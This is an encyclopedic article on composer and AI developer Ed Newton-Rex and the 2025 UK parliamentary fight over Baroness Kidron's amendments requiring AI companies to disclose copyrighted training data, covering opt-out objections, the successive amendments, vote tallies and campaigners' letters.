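# Ed Newton-Rex and the AI transparency amendments to the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill

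## Newton-Rex and the government's plan for AI training on copyrighted work

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was a British government bill on data protection, digital identity and the sharing of customer and business data. In 2025 it also became the subject of a dispute about copyright. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works in their training data (the text, images, music and other material used to build a model). Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords, led these transparency amendments, and the government resisted them. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had spent more than ten years building AI systems, most of them for music, was among the campaigners outside Parliament.

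### A composer in the AI industry

Newton-Rex is a choral composer. According to the King's College London profile *Ed Newton-Rex*, his publishers are Boosey & Hawkes and Novello, and he has written for groups including the King's Singers and the Choir of King's College, Cambridge. The profile dates his first company, the AI music generator Jukedeck, to 2010, while The Art Newspaper (2024) gives 2014. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought Jukedeck in 2019, and Newton-Rex ran ByteDance's AI music lab. He later led the audio team at Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. His team made Stable Audio, a music generator trained on licensed recordings, whose revenue was shared with the recordings' owners.

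He left Stability in November 2023, after the company had told the US Copyright Office that AI development was "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, Newton-Rex objected on legal and moral grounds. Fair use depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original, and he argued that generative models can produce works that compete with those they were trained on. He also thought it wrong for companies worth billions to take creators' work without permission when creators depend on copyright for their living. He called himself a supporter of generative AI and praised his former colleagues.

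On 17 January 2024 Newton-Rex launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies that get consent for their training data. Nine companies were certified at the launch. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* allows a developer to use only material that is in the public domain or that it owns or has licensed, and requires it to keep a record of the data behind every model. This requirement is relevant to the later argument in Parliament because small firms were already keeping the kind of record that many rights holders wanted from large ones, although a firm with a licensed catalogue has far less to list than one that copies much of the web. In December 2025 Fairly Trained listed 13 certified companies and models, most of them in music and none from the makers of the leading chatbots.

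Under Fairly Trained's certification, a licence from a record label or image library counts as consent, whether or not each musician or photographer has agreed. The certificate did not commit Newton-Rex to a view on opt-out schemes, which let a company train on a work unless the owner has objected. Fairly Trained's FAQ left open whether "giving creators an opt-out" was enough, but by the end of 2024 Newton-Rex had decided that it was not.

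Newton-Rex's best-known campaigning before the bill was the Statement on AI Training, a single sentence that he wrote. It calls the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of their makers and says this use "must not be permitted". He published it on 22 October 2024 with 10,000 signatures, according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*. Three days later the Authors Guild (2024) counted more than 30,000. Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* put the figure close to 50,000 in 2025, and King's College London put it above 50,000 by March 2026. The signatories include Kazuo Ishiguro, Julianne Moore and all five members of Radiohead.

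Anyone could sign, so the total measures the campaign's reach but is weak evidence of what share of working artists agreed. Lisinska (2024) criticised the statement at once in *Key Facts Missing in the Creative Community’s Statement on Unlicensed AI Training*, arguing that AI models learn from public material much as people always have, and that the signatories wanted protection from change when they should be adapting to it. The statement's single sentence opposes unlicensed training anywhere, and does not demand disclosure or mention British law.

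### The law and the four options

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government's consultation paper of 17 December 2024, states that under UK law, copying works to train a model "requires a licence from the relevant right holders unless an exception applies". The most relevant exception covers text and data mining, which means copying protected works so that a computer can analyse them. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows this for anyone who already has lawful access to the work, provided the copying is for the "sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". A university linguist may therefore copy a newspaper archive to count how often words occur, but a company that wants to sell a chatbot cannot rely on this exception.

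Some developers argue that a different exception, for temporary copies like those a web browser makes, also covers training. The government thought this unclear and described the law as a whole as disputed. Newton-Rex rejects that description. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, and according to the government, the leading developers train their models outside the UK, so British copyright law does not apply to that training.

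The consultation ran until 25 February 2025 and put forward four options.

| Option | Effect on AI training | Government's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Do nothing | The law stays as it is | Prolongs uncertainty for both sides |
| 1: Require licences in all cases | Developers need an express licence, and cannot escape the rule by training abroad | More control for owners, but less investment, and some models might never reach the UK |
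| 2: Broad exception | Developers may copy works for any purpose, with few or no conditions | Helps developers, but owners lose control and payment |
| 3: Exception with opt-out | Developers may copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has objected | Could meet the needs of both sides |

The government preferred Option 3, as it later confirmed in its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment*. It dropped the preference in March 2026, though Newton-Rex complained in PetaPixel's *UK Creatives Score Victory Against AI Companies in Training Dispute* (2026) that the opt-out was "still on the table". The exception would have covered commercial training, and "lawful access" would have included anything openly available on the internet. Owners who objected would have had to say so in a machine-readable form. Developers would then have needed a licence to use the work, and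 copying it without one would have infringed copyright. The government modelled the exception on a similar one in the European Union's 2019 copyright directive.

The government tied this exception to measures that would show what goes into a model, promising that "we will not introduce an exception without them". The measures might require developers to name specific works and datasets, identify the web crawlers that collect them, or answer requests for information. The government also warned that disclosure could burden small developers and expose trade secrets. Before the Lords had voted on anything, ministers had accepted that owners have trouble enforcing their rights without knowing who has used their work, and had said that regulation might be necessary. But they offered transparency in a package with an exception that Newton-Rex opposed.

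### The argument over opt-outs

A month before the consultation opened, Newton-Rex published *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), which lists ten objections to opt-out schemes. He put two of them to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 December 2025, after the bill had become law. The first was that owners cannot control downstream copies of their work, and the transcript, *AI and copyright* (2025), contains his clearest illustration of it.

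Newton-Rex gives an example from his own work as a choral composer. He writes a piece and sells the sheet music. A choir buys it, performs it and perhaps records it, and the recording is broadcast or put online. Nobody contacts him beforehand, because the choir has already paid for the music. If he wants to keep the piece out of training data, he can put a robots.txt file on his own website asking automated crawlers to stay away, but he cannot do this on the choir's website or the broadcaster's. He can attach a machine-readable label to his score, but the recording is a new file made by someone else and does not carry his label. Even if an owner labels a file, a platform may remove the label, as X does with some of the data attached to photographs.

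One possible solution is a central register of every work whose owner has objected, which developers could check their data against. Newton-Rex rejected this idea in the 2024 paper, arguing that recognition software misses altered copies and works inside other works, such as a composition inside a recording. He used the word "impossible", but he gave no error rates, and a list of hard cases can't support a claim that strong. The government had no ready answer either. It acknowledged that unmarked copies of a marked work may exist, suggested that developers might have to make efforts to avoid those too, and asked the public what those efforts should be.

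His second objection is that most people miss the chance to opt out. He told the committee that he had once run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and that "fewer than 10%" of those who could opt out did so. Some had missed the email and others were unsure what it meant. In the 2024 paper he gave a figure of 10% for members of the music library AudioSparx, who could withdraw from a training deal with Stability AI; this may be the same scheme. He also cited the internet company Cloudflare, which found in July 2024 that 16% of the hundred most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, compared with about 3% of the top million. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that AI companies must ask first. Newton-Rex thinks the gap exists because people do not know that they can refuse.

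That is probably right for many of them, but the numbers don't prove it. Stability shared revenue from its music generator with rights holders, so some of the AudioSparx members who did nothing may have been content with the deal. At the same committee hearing, Reema Selhi of DACS, which manages artists' copyright, said that 84% of 1,000 artists surveyed would license their work for AI if they were paid. Under option 3, owners who stayed silent would have received no licence fee, so they had a stronger reason to object than any AudioSparx member. Option 3 would also have treated silence as permission, although the figures show that it is poor evidence of consent.

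The most serious remaining objection is that opting out does not affect models already trained on a composer's work. Newton-Rex knew of no scheme that had forced a company to retrain a model from scratch.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that backed option 3, made the fullest case on the other side. It compared AI models to office workers who read the news, earn money from what they know and owe the newspaper nothing beyond the price of access. It argued that forbidding a model to learn from the open web would come close to forbidding those workers to do the same. A paper from Onward, a centre-right think tank, made a similar argument and added that copyright law has never set an amount above which learning becomes unlawful. According to Publishers Weekly, Newton-Rex replied at a forum in Washington in 2025 that artists have always accepted learning from one another as part of the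 bargain, whereas a company that scrapes everything it can is building "a highly scalable competitor". Another difficulty with the comparison is that a person can read without making a copy, while a developer generally downloads one. Onward's paper treated that copy as temporary and incidental, but conceded that no British court had tested the point.

If the comparison with reading does hold, it undermines the opt-out in option 3, because nobody needs an author's permission to learn from a book. Onward's author more or less accepted this and preferred a broad exception. He would tolerate an opt-out only if it relied on established tools such as robots.txt, without heavy disclosure duties or a database of works. Newton-Rex's choir example shows why that version would fail. The Tony Blair Institute admitted that robots.txt was inadequate and called for new standards and for tools that track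 content across the web. Such tools might one day find the choir's recording, but they would not help a composer who never heard that he had to register.

Newton-Rex therefore has the stronger case on opt-outs as a means of control, but his case is weaker on geography. Both think tanks pointed out that, even under a strict British rule, a company could copy the same works in a country that allows it and then offer the finished model in Britain. Trying to keep such models out could deprive British users of the best ones. Nothing in his paper on opt-outs answers this objection. He did show that licensing is feasible. He told the committee about at least 30 large deals made before 2025, HarperCollins licensing books at $5,000 each, and an agreement for 800,000 songs that he had worked on at Stability. Those deals all covered catalogues with a single seller, so they are weak evidence that a developer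 could reach agreements with the millions of separate people who write on the web.

### A plan outside the bill

None of these options was in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which changed no copyright law. The opt-out existed only in a consultation paper, and the government had not yet decided what form any legislation would take. A member of Parliament who voted against the transparency amendments was therefore not voting for the opt-out, and the amendments' defeat left copyright owners' rights unchanged. The bill and the consultation are easy to confuse because they overlapped. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, copyright and AI became a major subject of debate on the bill while the consultation was still open.

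A bill normally becomes law only when the Lords and the Commons have agreed on the same text. If they differ, the bill passes back and forth between them in a stage known as ping-pong, and each House may accept, reject or replace the other's changes. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright and AI*, traced the ping-pong over the data bill to the creative industries' anger at option 3. The consultation gave peers nothing to vote on, but the data bill was already before them.

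## What the amendments said and how the government defeated them

Before the data bill, Kidron had proposed a copyright amendment to a bill on digital markets in January 2024, when Labour was in opposition. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch said then that she hoped the earlier bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". Kidron read those words back to her on 2 June 2025, according to the debate transcript in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). By then Jones was a minister and was asking the Lords to reject the fourth version of Kidron's transparency amendments.

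Over those four versions, Kidron gave up most of her original demands. Ministers agreed to write reports and later agreed to finish them sooner.

### The January clauses

On 28 January 2025 the Lords voted by 145 to 126 to add Kidron's first set of clauses, The Independent reported in *Government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI data scraping*. The clauses went well beyond disclosure and would have required any general-purpose AI model with links to the UK to comply with British copyright law at every stage of its development. The same rule would have applied to web crawlers. Companies could not have avoided it by training their models abroad. In her evidence to MPs, *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Kidron pointed out that the Online Safety Act already regulates foreign companies' services in this way.

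The disclosure rules would have required companies to identify their crawlers, use separate ones for search engines and for AI training, and let copyright owners find out which of their individual works had gone into a model. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, could have fined companies that disobeyed, and copyright owners could have taken them to court.

A trade association for large technology firms warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Kidron replied that copyright owners would learn only about their own work, and that a company's real secrets are how it selects and weights its data. Her reply is convincing for a single novelist but weaker if thousands of owners pool their answers, because together they could work out much of what the company had selected.

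Lord Vallance, the technology minister, told the Lords that legislating without evidence about impact or enforcement would be "premature". The Conservative front bench did not support the clauses either, and its spokesman, Viscount Camrose, wanted the consultation to finish first. The Commons, where Labour had a large majority, later removed the clauses. According to Kidron, ministers objected that the clauses were too comprehensive.

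### Amendment 49B: disclosure with penalties

Kidron's next version, amendment 49B, dropped the separation of crawlers, the owners' right to sue, and the rule that foreign-trained models must comply with British copyright law. It kept only a duty to disclose, with penalties. The full text is in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

Under 49B, ministers "must" make regulations (detailed rules issued under an Act) covering any business that offered a service with an AI model, if the service had many British users or was aimed at them. The business would have to publish information about the material used in training, in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks up documents while it answers. It would also have to give owners an "effective mechanism" for identifying every work of theirs that it had used,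 and disclose each crawler's name, its purpose and the legal entity responsible for it.

The regulations also had to provide for enforcement, using the powers to investigate and fine that the bill already contained for its rules on business data. Ministers could set lighter rules for small companies. They would have had 12 months from the passing of the Act to put draft regulations before Parliament, and both Houses would then have had to approve them.

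The Lords backed 49B on 12 May by 272 to 125. The majority had grown so much since January because 156 Conservatives voted for the amendment, including Camrose, according to the division list in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). In the Commons two days later, the Conservative spokesman said his party had worried that earlier versions were unworkable and too prescriptive, but could support this one.

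Before the Commons debate of 14 May, the Deputy Speaker announced that amendment 49B engaged financial privilege, meaning that it touched on the Commons' control of public money. MPs could still have accepted the amendment, in which case she would have recorded, as is customary, that the House had waived its privilege. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and for the creative industries, said the government would not choose to waive it. According to Westminster Brief, he explained that the Chair decides whether privilege is engaged on the advice of the clerks, under motions dating from 1671 and 1678, and that any system of enforcement is likely to cost money. Kidron had conceded this last point in her evidence, calling extra capacity for the Information Commissioner "a small price to pay".

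The Commons rejected 49B, and their only formal reason was that it "would involve charges on public funds". When the Commons claim financial privilege in this way, the Lords by convention do not insist on their amendment, though they may propose a different one. Kidron therefore could not send 49B back unchanged, and the official reply did not address whether AI companies should disclose anything. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, suspected that this was the purpose. Bryant answered that the House invokes privilege, not the government. This is procedurally correct, but the government's majority decided whether to waive it.

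### Amendment 49D: "must" becomes "may"

Kidron responded with amendment 49D, which the Lords passed on 19 May. Ministers still "must" make regulations, and the regulations still "must" require companies to tell copyright owners which of their works they had used and how they had obtained them. But the regulations no longer "must make provision for enforcement", as they did under 49B; under 49D they "may" do so.

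Kidron also dropped the list of details about each crawler and the requirement to publish the information, though companies would still have to inform copyright owners. The wait for regulations could now be 18 months instead of 12. Ministers had by then added their own duty to the bill, to report on copyright and AI within 12 months, and 49D gave them six months after that report to produce draft regulations.

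Even so, the Deputy Speaker ruled on 22 May that 49D engaged financial privilege, and the Commons rejected it for the same formal reason, in identical words. During the debate two MPs protested that "may" committed the government to no spending, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Penalties had indeed become optional, but the regulations were still compulsory, and a power to set up enforcement can lead to public spending even if nobody is obliged to use it. The Deputy Speaker did not say whether the compulsory regulations or the enforcement power had decided the matter.

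In his opening speech that day, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had criticised 49D because it "does not include powers of enforcement". This was inaccurate, since the text allowed ministers to create them. His point about discretion was stronger, because the amendment didn't say how ministers should use the power, so each of his successors could use it differently. Still, Kidron faced objections whether she made enforcement compulsory or optional, since the Commons had rejected her compulsory version because of the cost.

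### Amendment 49F: a statement and a draft bill

The last version, which a House of Lords paper set out on 27 May, placed duties on the government rather than on AI companies. The technology secretary would have to make a statement to the Commons within three months of publishing the report on copyright and AI. The statement would cover the scale of copyright infringement in AI training, the harm to the economy and to smaller British AI firms, and whether existing powers were adequate. On the same day, the government would have to publish a draft bill on transparency and send it to committees of both Houses for scrutiny.

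A draft bill has no legal force, and Parliament might never have passed it. But the draft had to be stricter than 49D in some ways. It had to include enforcement and require companies to name any third parties that had supplied them with data. Kidron could be stricter because publishing a draft costs the public almost nothing.

This time the Commons could not rely on financial privilege and had to give substantive reasons, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. They argued that the statement was unnecessary because the bill already required a report and an economic impact assessment, and that it was not appropriate to make a minister publish draft legislation within three months of those documents.

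Bryant added a constitutional objection on 3 June. He argued that no session of Parliament can bind a later one, and said he could not think of any bill in history that had dictated the contents of a future bill. He also asked who would decide whether the draft's enforcement measures were good enough. But there was a precedent in section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which required the government to publish a draft bill on environmental principles within six months and listed what it had to contain. A duty to publish a draft does not force a later Parliament to pass it. Bryant made a stronger, practical point that a draft bill followed by a real one might take longer than going straight to legislation.

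### The votes

The table lists the votes for and against each motion. The Lords totals include the tellers, the members who count the votes, which probably explains why some reports gave 287 for 19 May. For 14 May, Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) lists 297 MPs in favour, while TheyWorkForYou's page of the same title (2025) lists 294. The MP Valerie Vaz (2025) records that the Commons agreed to the government's final changes on 10 June.

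| Date (2025) | House and question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords: add the first clauses | 145–126 | The Independent |
| 12 May | Lords: propose 49B | 272–125 | UK Parliament |
| 14 May | Commons: reject 49B | 297–168 | Beyond the Vote |
| 19 May | Lords: propose 49D | 289–118 | UK Parliament |
| 22 May | Commons: reject 49D | 195–124 | Beyond the Vote |
| 2 June | Lords: propose 49F | 242–116 | UK Parliament |
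| 3 June | Commons: reject 49F | 317–185 | Beyond the Vote |
| 4 June | Lords: insist on 49F | 221–116 | Parallel Parliament |
| 10 June | Commons: reject 49F again and offer other changes | Carried | Vaz |

Support in the Lords peaked with Amendment 49D, when 18 Labour peers voted against their own government, up from seven a week earlier. The number of peers voting with the government fell in each round from 12 May to 2 June, a decline that Lord Dobbs, a Conservative, compared to Napoleon's retreat from Moscow.

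### Why ministers refused

Ministers said throughout that they favoured transparency. They mainly argued that Parliament should deal with it together with licensing, technical standards, enforcement and the copyright status of works made by AI. Bryant wanted to legislate "in the round, rather than just piecemeal". On 3 June he said that someone prominent in music had told him in detail what disclosure would need to look like in that industry, and had added that publishing would need something completely different. According to Westminster Brief, he also argued that a duty to disclose is useless if companies can ignore it.

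Both 49B and 49D left such details to regulations, so ministers could have written separate rules for songs and books. Bryant replied that regulations are a poor way to create a new regime and possibly a new offence, because Parliament can accept or reject them but cannot amend them. This objection is reasonable against 49D, which said little about enforcement, but has less force against 49B, which relied on powers that Parliament was already approving in the same bill. Lord Freyberg, an independent peer, also disputed the claim that disclosure without enforcement would achieve nothing, arguing that some companies would comply because they want to obey the law.

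Ministers also said that they had to analyse about 11,500 responses to the consultation before deciding anything. Kidron answered that the great majority came from creative companies and individuals who needed transparency at once, while Bryant said the responses were more varied than people assumed. Neither gave a breakdown in these debates. The need to analyse responses was a strong argument against the January clauses, which peers passed while the consultation was still open, but a weaker one against 49D, which let ministers finish their analysis and publish their report before they drafted any rules.

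Bryant also objected that none of the amendments would help artists immediately. This was true, but he had no faster plan. When an MP asked him for a timetable on 3 June, he answered "As soon as possible, I'm afraid" and said he could not guarantee a date.

Ministers also argued that the elected House should have the last word, as it had voted repeatedly for the bill. Bryant noted that Labour held barely a fifth of the seats in the Lords. He said both main parties had promised the bill before the 2024 election, and that by tradition the Lords do not obstruct such promises. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, denied that the bill was a manifesto commitment. Kidron's amendments removed none of the measures that the parties had promised, so the government's objection was about delay.

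The delay held up a bill that Jones told the Lords would add £10 billion to the economy and save the health service 140,000 hours a year. The bill also created offences for making sexual deepfakes and helped bereaved parents to preserve a dead child's online data. Bryant warned that the European Union might not renew the decisions that let personal data flow freely to Britain unless the law was settled soon. Kidron resented the suggestion that she would sacrifice the bill's other measures, because the provisions for bereaved parents had come from her own earlier campaign.

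She thought the real obstacle was a lack of political will, and argued that the government was "aiding and abetting" theft by refusing to act. On 4 June she said ministers had "not been entirely straightforward with their assurances", a milder charge than the accusation of lying that some accounts attribute to her. Her reason was that the sector would lose money and jobs during the three or more years that a change in the law might take. A week later, Jones denied that the government had misled anyone.

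Several peers suspected American pressure. Lord Pannick, an independent peer and barrister, asked how much weight the government had given to American concerns. Jones replied that there were "no side deals" in the trade agreement with the United States, which did not fully answer his question.

### The vote that put the bill at risk

Until June, the Lords had answered each rejection by dropping the old text and proposing a new one. On 4 June Kidron asked them to insist on 49F as it stood. If the Commons had then insisted on rejecting it and offered nothing in its place, the two Houses would have reached a deadlock known as double insistence, and the whole bill would have fallen.

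Jones accused the motion's supporters of being willing to collapse the bill. Kidron replied that the Lords could not do this by themselves, because the Commons could still accept 49F or offer an alternative. She said she had checked with the parliamentary clerks that her motion would not kill the bill. She was right about the procedure, but her motion did give the Commons a choice that could have killed the bill. To limit that risk, she promised to accept whatever the Commons decided and not to press her case again.

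The prospect divided Kidron's Labour supporters. Lord Knight, who had voted for 49D, now backed the government because he feared losing the bill and thought ministers had shifted their position slightly. Lord Brennan agreed with her arguments but would not defy the elected House again for an amendment he considered inadequate. Lord Rooker, who had sat in the Commons for 27 years, still supported her. He argued that MPs had so far only been able to say yes or no, and that sending 49F back would force the government to offer something. The Lords voted by 221 to 116 to insist on 49F.

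Rooker was right, up to a point. On 10 June the Commons insisted on rejecting 49F but offered amendments in lieu, which kept the bill alive. Westminster Brief records Bryant presenting them as a response to the Lords:

- The report on copyright and AI and the economic impact assessment would be due within nine months of the Act, instead of 12.
- The report would also have to cover enforcement, including by a regulator, and AI systems developed abroad.
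- If the two documents were not ready within six months, ministers would have to give Parliament a progress statement.

Jones had already put the same changes to the Lords on 4 June, before they voted to insist. The vote therefore forced the Commons to offer an alternative, but the government made no new concessions. None of the changes required an AI company to disclose anything.

When the bill returned to the Lords on 11 June, Jones moved that peers drop 49F and accept the Commons' changes. Kidron kept her promise and proposed nothing, though she called the government's conduct "as cynical as it is bewildering". Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, made a last attempt with a different amendment, described in Westminster Brief. It would have changed the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act to make AI companies state publicly which copyright works they had used and how they had obtained them.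 Licensed works would be exempt, which gave companies a reason to seek licences. Copyright owners would enforce the duty in court, so it would need no public money. The day before, Bryant had told MPs that enforcing copyright was a matter for owners and not for the government, which helped Berkeley's argument.

Berkeley said he did not want to force a vote but would if the government gave no meaningful response. His clause did not become part of the bill. The Lords accepted the Commons' changes that day, and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

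## Newton-Rex's case for disclosure and the artists' letters

Two days before the Lords voted on amendment 49B, more than 400 people and organisations in the creative industries, including Elton John, Paul McCartney, Kate Bush and Kazuo Ishiguro, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. They asked him to accept Kidron's amendment and urged members of both Houses to vote for it. The Guardian's *Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa among artists urging Starmer to rethink AI* (2025) first reported the letter on 10 May, and InPublishing's *The creative industry writes to the Prime Minister* reproduces the full text.

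The signatories' argument was mostly economic. They said that if AI companies had to disclose the works they used, creators and developers could agree licences, and Britain would earn money by supplying the material. Otherwise it would give its work away to "a handful of powerful overseas tech companies". Executives signed too, including the British heads of Sony Music and Warner Music, the chairman of Getty Images and the chief executive of the Financial Times. Their companies own large catalogues and had the most to gain from a licensing market, whereas a songwriter with no publisher could expect less.

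Accounts differ on who organised the letter. The Guardian names Kidron, while Music Business Worldwide's *UK government faces second House of Lords defeat over AI copyright rules* names the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which describes itself as a group of more than 70 rights holders, AI businesses and creative organisations. Both could be right, since the coalition supported Kidron's amendments. Newton-Rex is one of several dozen signatories listed under "Music", and neither account describes him as helping to organise the letter.

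The government replied that it would consider no changes "unless we are completely satisfied they work for creators", according to the BBC's *Elton John and Dua Lipa seek protection from AI*. This reassurance concerned the opt-out. The signatories had asked for disclosure, and on that the government offered only its planned report and economic impact assessment.

Later that month Elton John called the government "absolute losers" on BBC One's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* and said he felt "incredibly betrayed", as Music Week's *Elton John calls government 'absolute losers' over AI proposals* reported. He also called Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, a "bit of a moron", according to Zemler's *Elton John calls UK government ‘absolute losers’ over AI copyright plans*. He was angry about the plan to let AI companies use creators' work without paying, which was in the consultation and not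 in the bill. A source close to Kyle had already told The Guardian that Kyle no longer preferred the opt-out.

### The silent album and Newton-Rex's own statements

Newton-Rex's most visible protest while the bill was in Parliament was also about the consultation. *Is This What We Want?*, an album of 12 recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, came out on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. The album's website, *Is This What We Want?* (2025), credits more than 1,000 musicians as co-writers, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Hans Zimmer. Bachtrack (2025) names Newton-Rex as the organiser, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) credits him with the concept. He said the empty rooms symbolised what he thought the government's proposals would lead to, including "a negative effect on people's livelihoods".

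The album reached number 38 in the UK chart, according to a later post on its website, *Vinyl release, with bonus track from Paul McCartney*. McCartney's track is another recording of an empty studio, and profits from the vinyl edition go to the charity Help Musicians. On the day of the original release, The Times printed a letter from Kate Bush, Stephen Fry, Tom Stoppard and others opposing the government's plans, according to London Freelance.

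Newton-Rex had commented on the bill in January, after the Lords passed Kidron's first clauses, writing that she "managed to get the House of Lords to approve her amendments". The software developer Simon Willison quoted the comment on his weblog.

During the consultation he also argued for disclosure without the copyright exception that ministers had tied to it. Disclosure would be far less useful with the exception, he said, because owners would learn that companies had used their work just as the law stopped treating most of that use as infringement. He wanted companies to publish the web addresses they had collected material from, with dates, and to name the datasets they had obtained from others. They would also have to disclose any synthetic data (material generated by another AI model) and what that model had been trained on. Without this last rule, a company could train one model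 on copyrighted books, use it to write new text, and list only the new text as the source for a second model.

There is little record of what Newton-Rex himself said in May and June, when the bill was passing between the Houses. It consists mainly of the letter of 10 May and another of 30 May about whether ministers had misdescribed the law.

### The dispute over legal certainty

In its consultation paper, the UK government wrote that the application of copyright law to AI training was "disputed" and that "legal uncertainty" was undermining investment. This wording affected how people would see the proposed exception, which would settle a doubtful question if the law was unclear but take a right away from copyright owners if the law already required a licence. Kidron told the Lords in January that the only real uncertainty was about "who will be the winners and losers in the race for AI".

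Ministers changed their language unevenly during the spring. On 23 April Chris Bryant told MPs that he was "not reiterating the line" about legal certainty, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025). He said individual creators had written to him because they did not know where they stood, whereas a company such as Getty Images could go to court. On 10 May a government spokesperson still told The Guardian that "uncertainty over how our copyright framework operates" was holding back growth. Four days later Bryant wrote in a parliamentary answer, also on Parallel Parliament, that the copyright regime "is clear" about owners' rights, and that anyone using a work needs permission or an existing exception.

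On 22 May, Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, accused ministers of repeating "a mantra" about uncertainty. Kyle replied that he had not used the word and that existing copyright law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose", according to Parallel Parliament.

Eight days later, Newton-Rex was the first signatory of an open letter to Kyle, *UK government correction of misleading claims on AI & copyright* (2025). The letter names no author, but his place at the top of the list suggests that he started it. It gathered 677 signatures, mostly from people much less famous than those who had written to Starmer, including illustrators, composers, staff of the music publisher de Wolfe and a cashier. The signatories quoted Kyle's press release from the launch of the consultation, in which he referred to "uncertainty about how copyright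 law applies to AI". If that quotation is accurate, his denial in the Commons was wrong. They welcomed the change of language but wanted him to admit publicly that the consultation had misled people who answered it.

Kyle does not appear to have replied to them in public. Dinenage had written to him on 28 May about the government's justification for its proposals, and he wrote to her committee about AI and copyright on 12 June.

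The signatories stated that commercial AI training on copyrighted work without a licence "is illegal in the UK", but gave no legal reasoning. Newton-Rex had given some during the consultation. He pointed out that the exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. He also noted that when Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the copying of its pictures for training, Stability argued that the training had happened abroad, not that it would have been lawful in Britain.

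This is good evidence, but the judge never ruled on the question. Getty dropped the claim because it could not prove that the training had taken place in Britain. In *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), lawyers at Simmons & Simmons agreed that copying works in the UK for commercial AI training requires a licence, but a law firm's article in National Law Review described the legislation as "currently uncertain". RAi UK (2025), a network of academic researchers, told the consultation that the framework was "not clear or user-friendly".

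Newton-Rex probably has the better reading of the statute, but "no uncertainty" goes too far because no British court has decided the point. He came close to conceding this in December 2025, when he told the Communications and Digital Committee that copyright lawyers in both Britain and America hold "very different views" on AI training. He added that they knew far more about copyright law than he did.

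At the same hearing Newton-Rex said that the government had told the Commons "in at least nine instances" that the law was uncertain, and he later attributed all nine to Bryant. He gave no dates, and Hansard, the official record of debates, supports the substance of his complaint better than the number. On 18 December 2024 the government told MPs that the application of copyright law to training was "fiercely disputed". In an exchange that the Conservative MP John Whittingdale reproduces on his website, Bryant said he wanted developers to have "the legal certainty that they need", which implies that they lacked it. Bryant's remark in April about "the line" on legal certainty shows that ministers had been using one. But these are only three passages, and none contains the words that Newton-Rex attributed to Bryant, "Copyright law is uncertain".

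Newton-Rex also told the committee that these messages had led some British AI companies to delay buying licences. Reema Selhi of the artists' copyright body DACS had seen this directly. DACS had approached almost every company that makes image generators, and many replied that they would wait for the consultation's result. They were waiting to see whether the law would change, so their replies don't show that anyone had misunderstood the existing law. Newton-Rex drew the same distinction when he said he wanted the government to be clear about its plans.

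### Whether companies could disclose their training data

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that amendment 49B would impose "technically difficult and costly legal requirements". In Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*, she also complained that developers would have to disclose every work they used. Viscount Colville, a member of the Lords committee, raised a similar objection with Newton-Rex in December, saying developers had repeatedly told him that collecting all the web addresses behind a large dataset would make it too expensive to build models in Britain.

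Newton-Rex answered that companies already have the addresses. A developer expects to train another model within a year or so and does not want to start from nothing, so it keeps a record of where its material came from. He described how the German organisation LAION assembled the 5 billion images behind Stable Diffusion. LAION started with Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages dating back to 2007. It searched those pages for image tags, the pieces of code that give an image's address, and then fetched the images. LAION could not have collected them without the addresses, so publishing the addresses would require no new research. Colville asked whether the "black box" problem made disclosure impossible. Newton-Rex replied that it is hard to explain how a trained model works, but that this does not affect whether its developer kept a list of the training data.

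His historical examples come from OpenAI. When the company described GPT-1, an early language model, it named the collection of 7,087 self-published books it had trained it on, so anyone can check which books they were. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered 8 million documents by following links from popular posts on the forum Reddit. It explained this method and published a list of the most common source websites. Newton-Rex told the committee that the list covered the top 100,000, and later corrected the figure to 1,000.

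The correction weakens the example, because a newspaper might find its website among 1,000 domains but would not learn which articles OpenAI had taken, and the owner of a small site would probably learn nothing. The Pile is a better example. EleutherAI, a group that wanted researchers to have open data, compiled this large dataset and made its contents public, including almost 200,000 pirated books. Newton-Rex said that companies including Meta, Apple and Nvidia later used those books.

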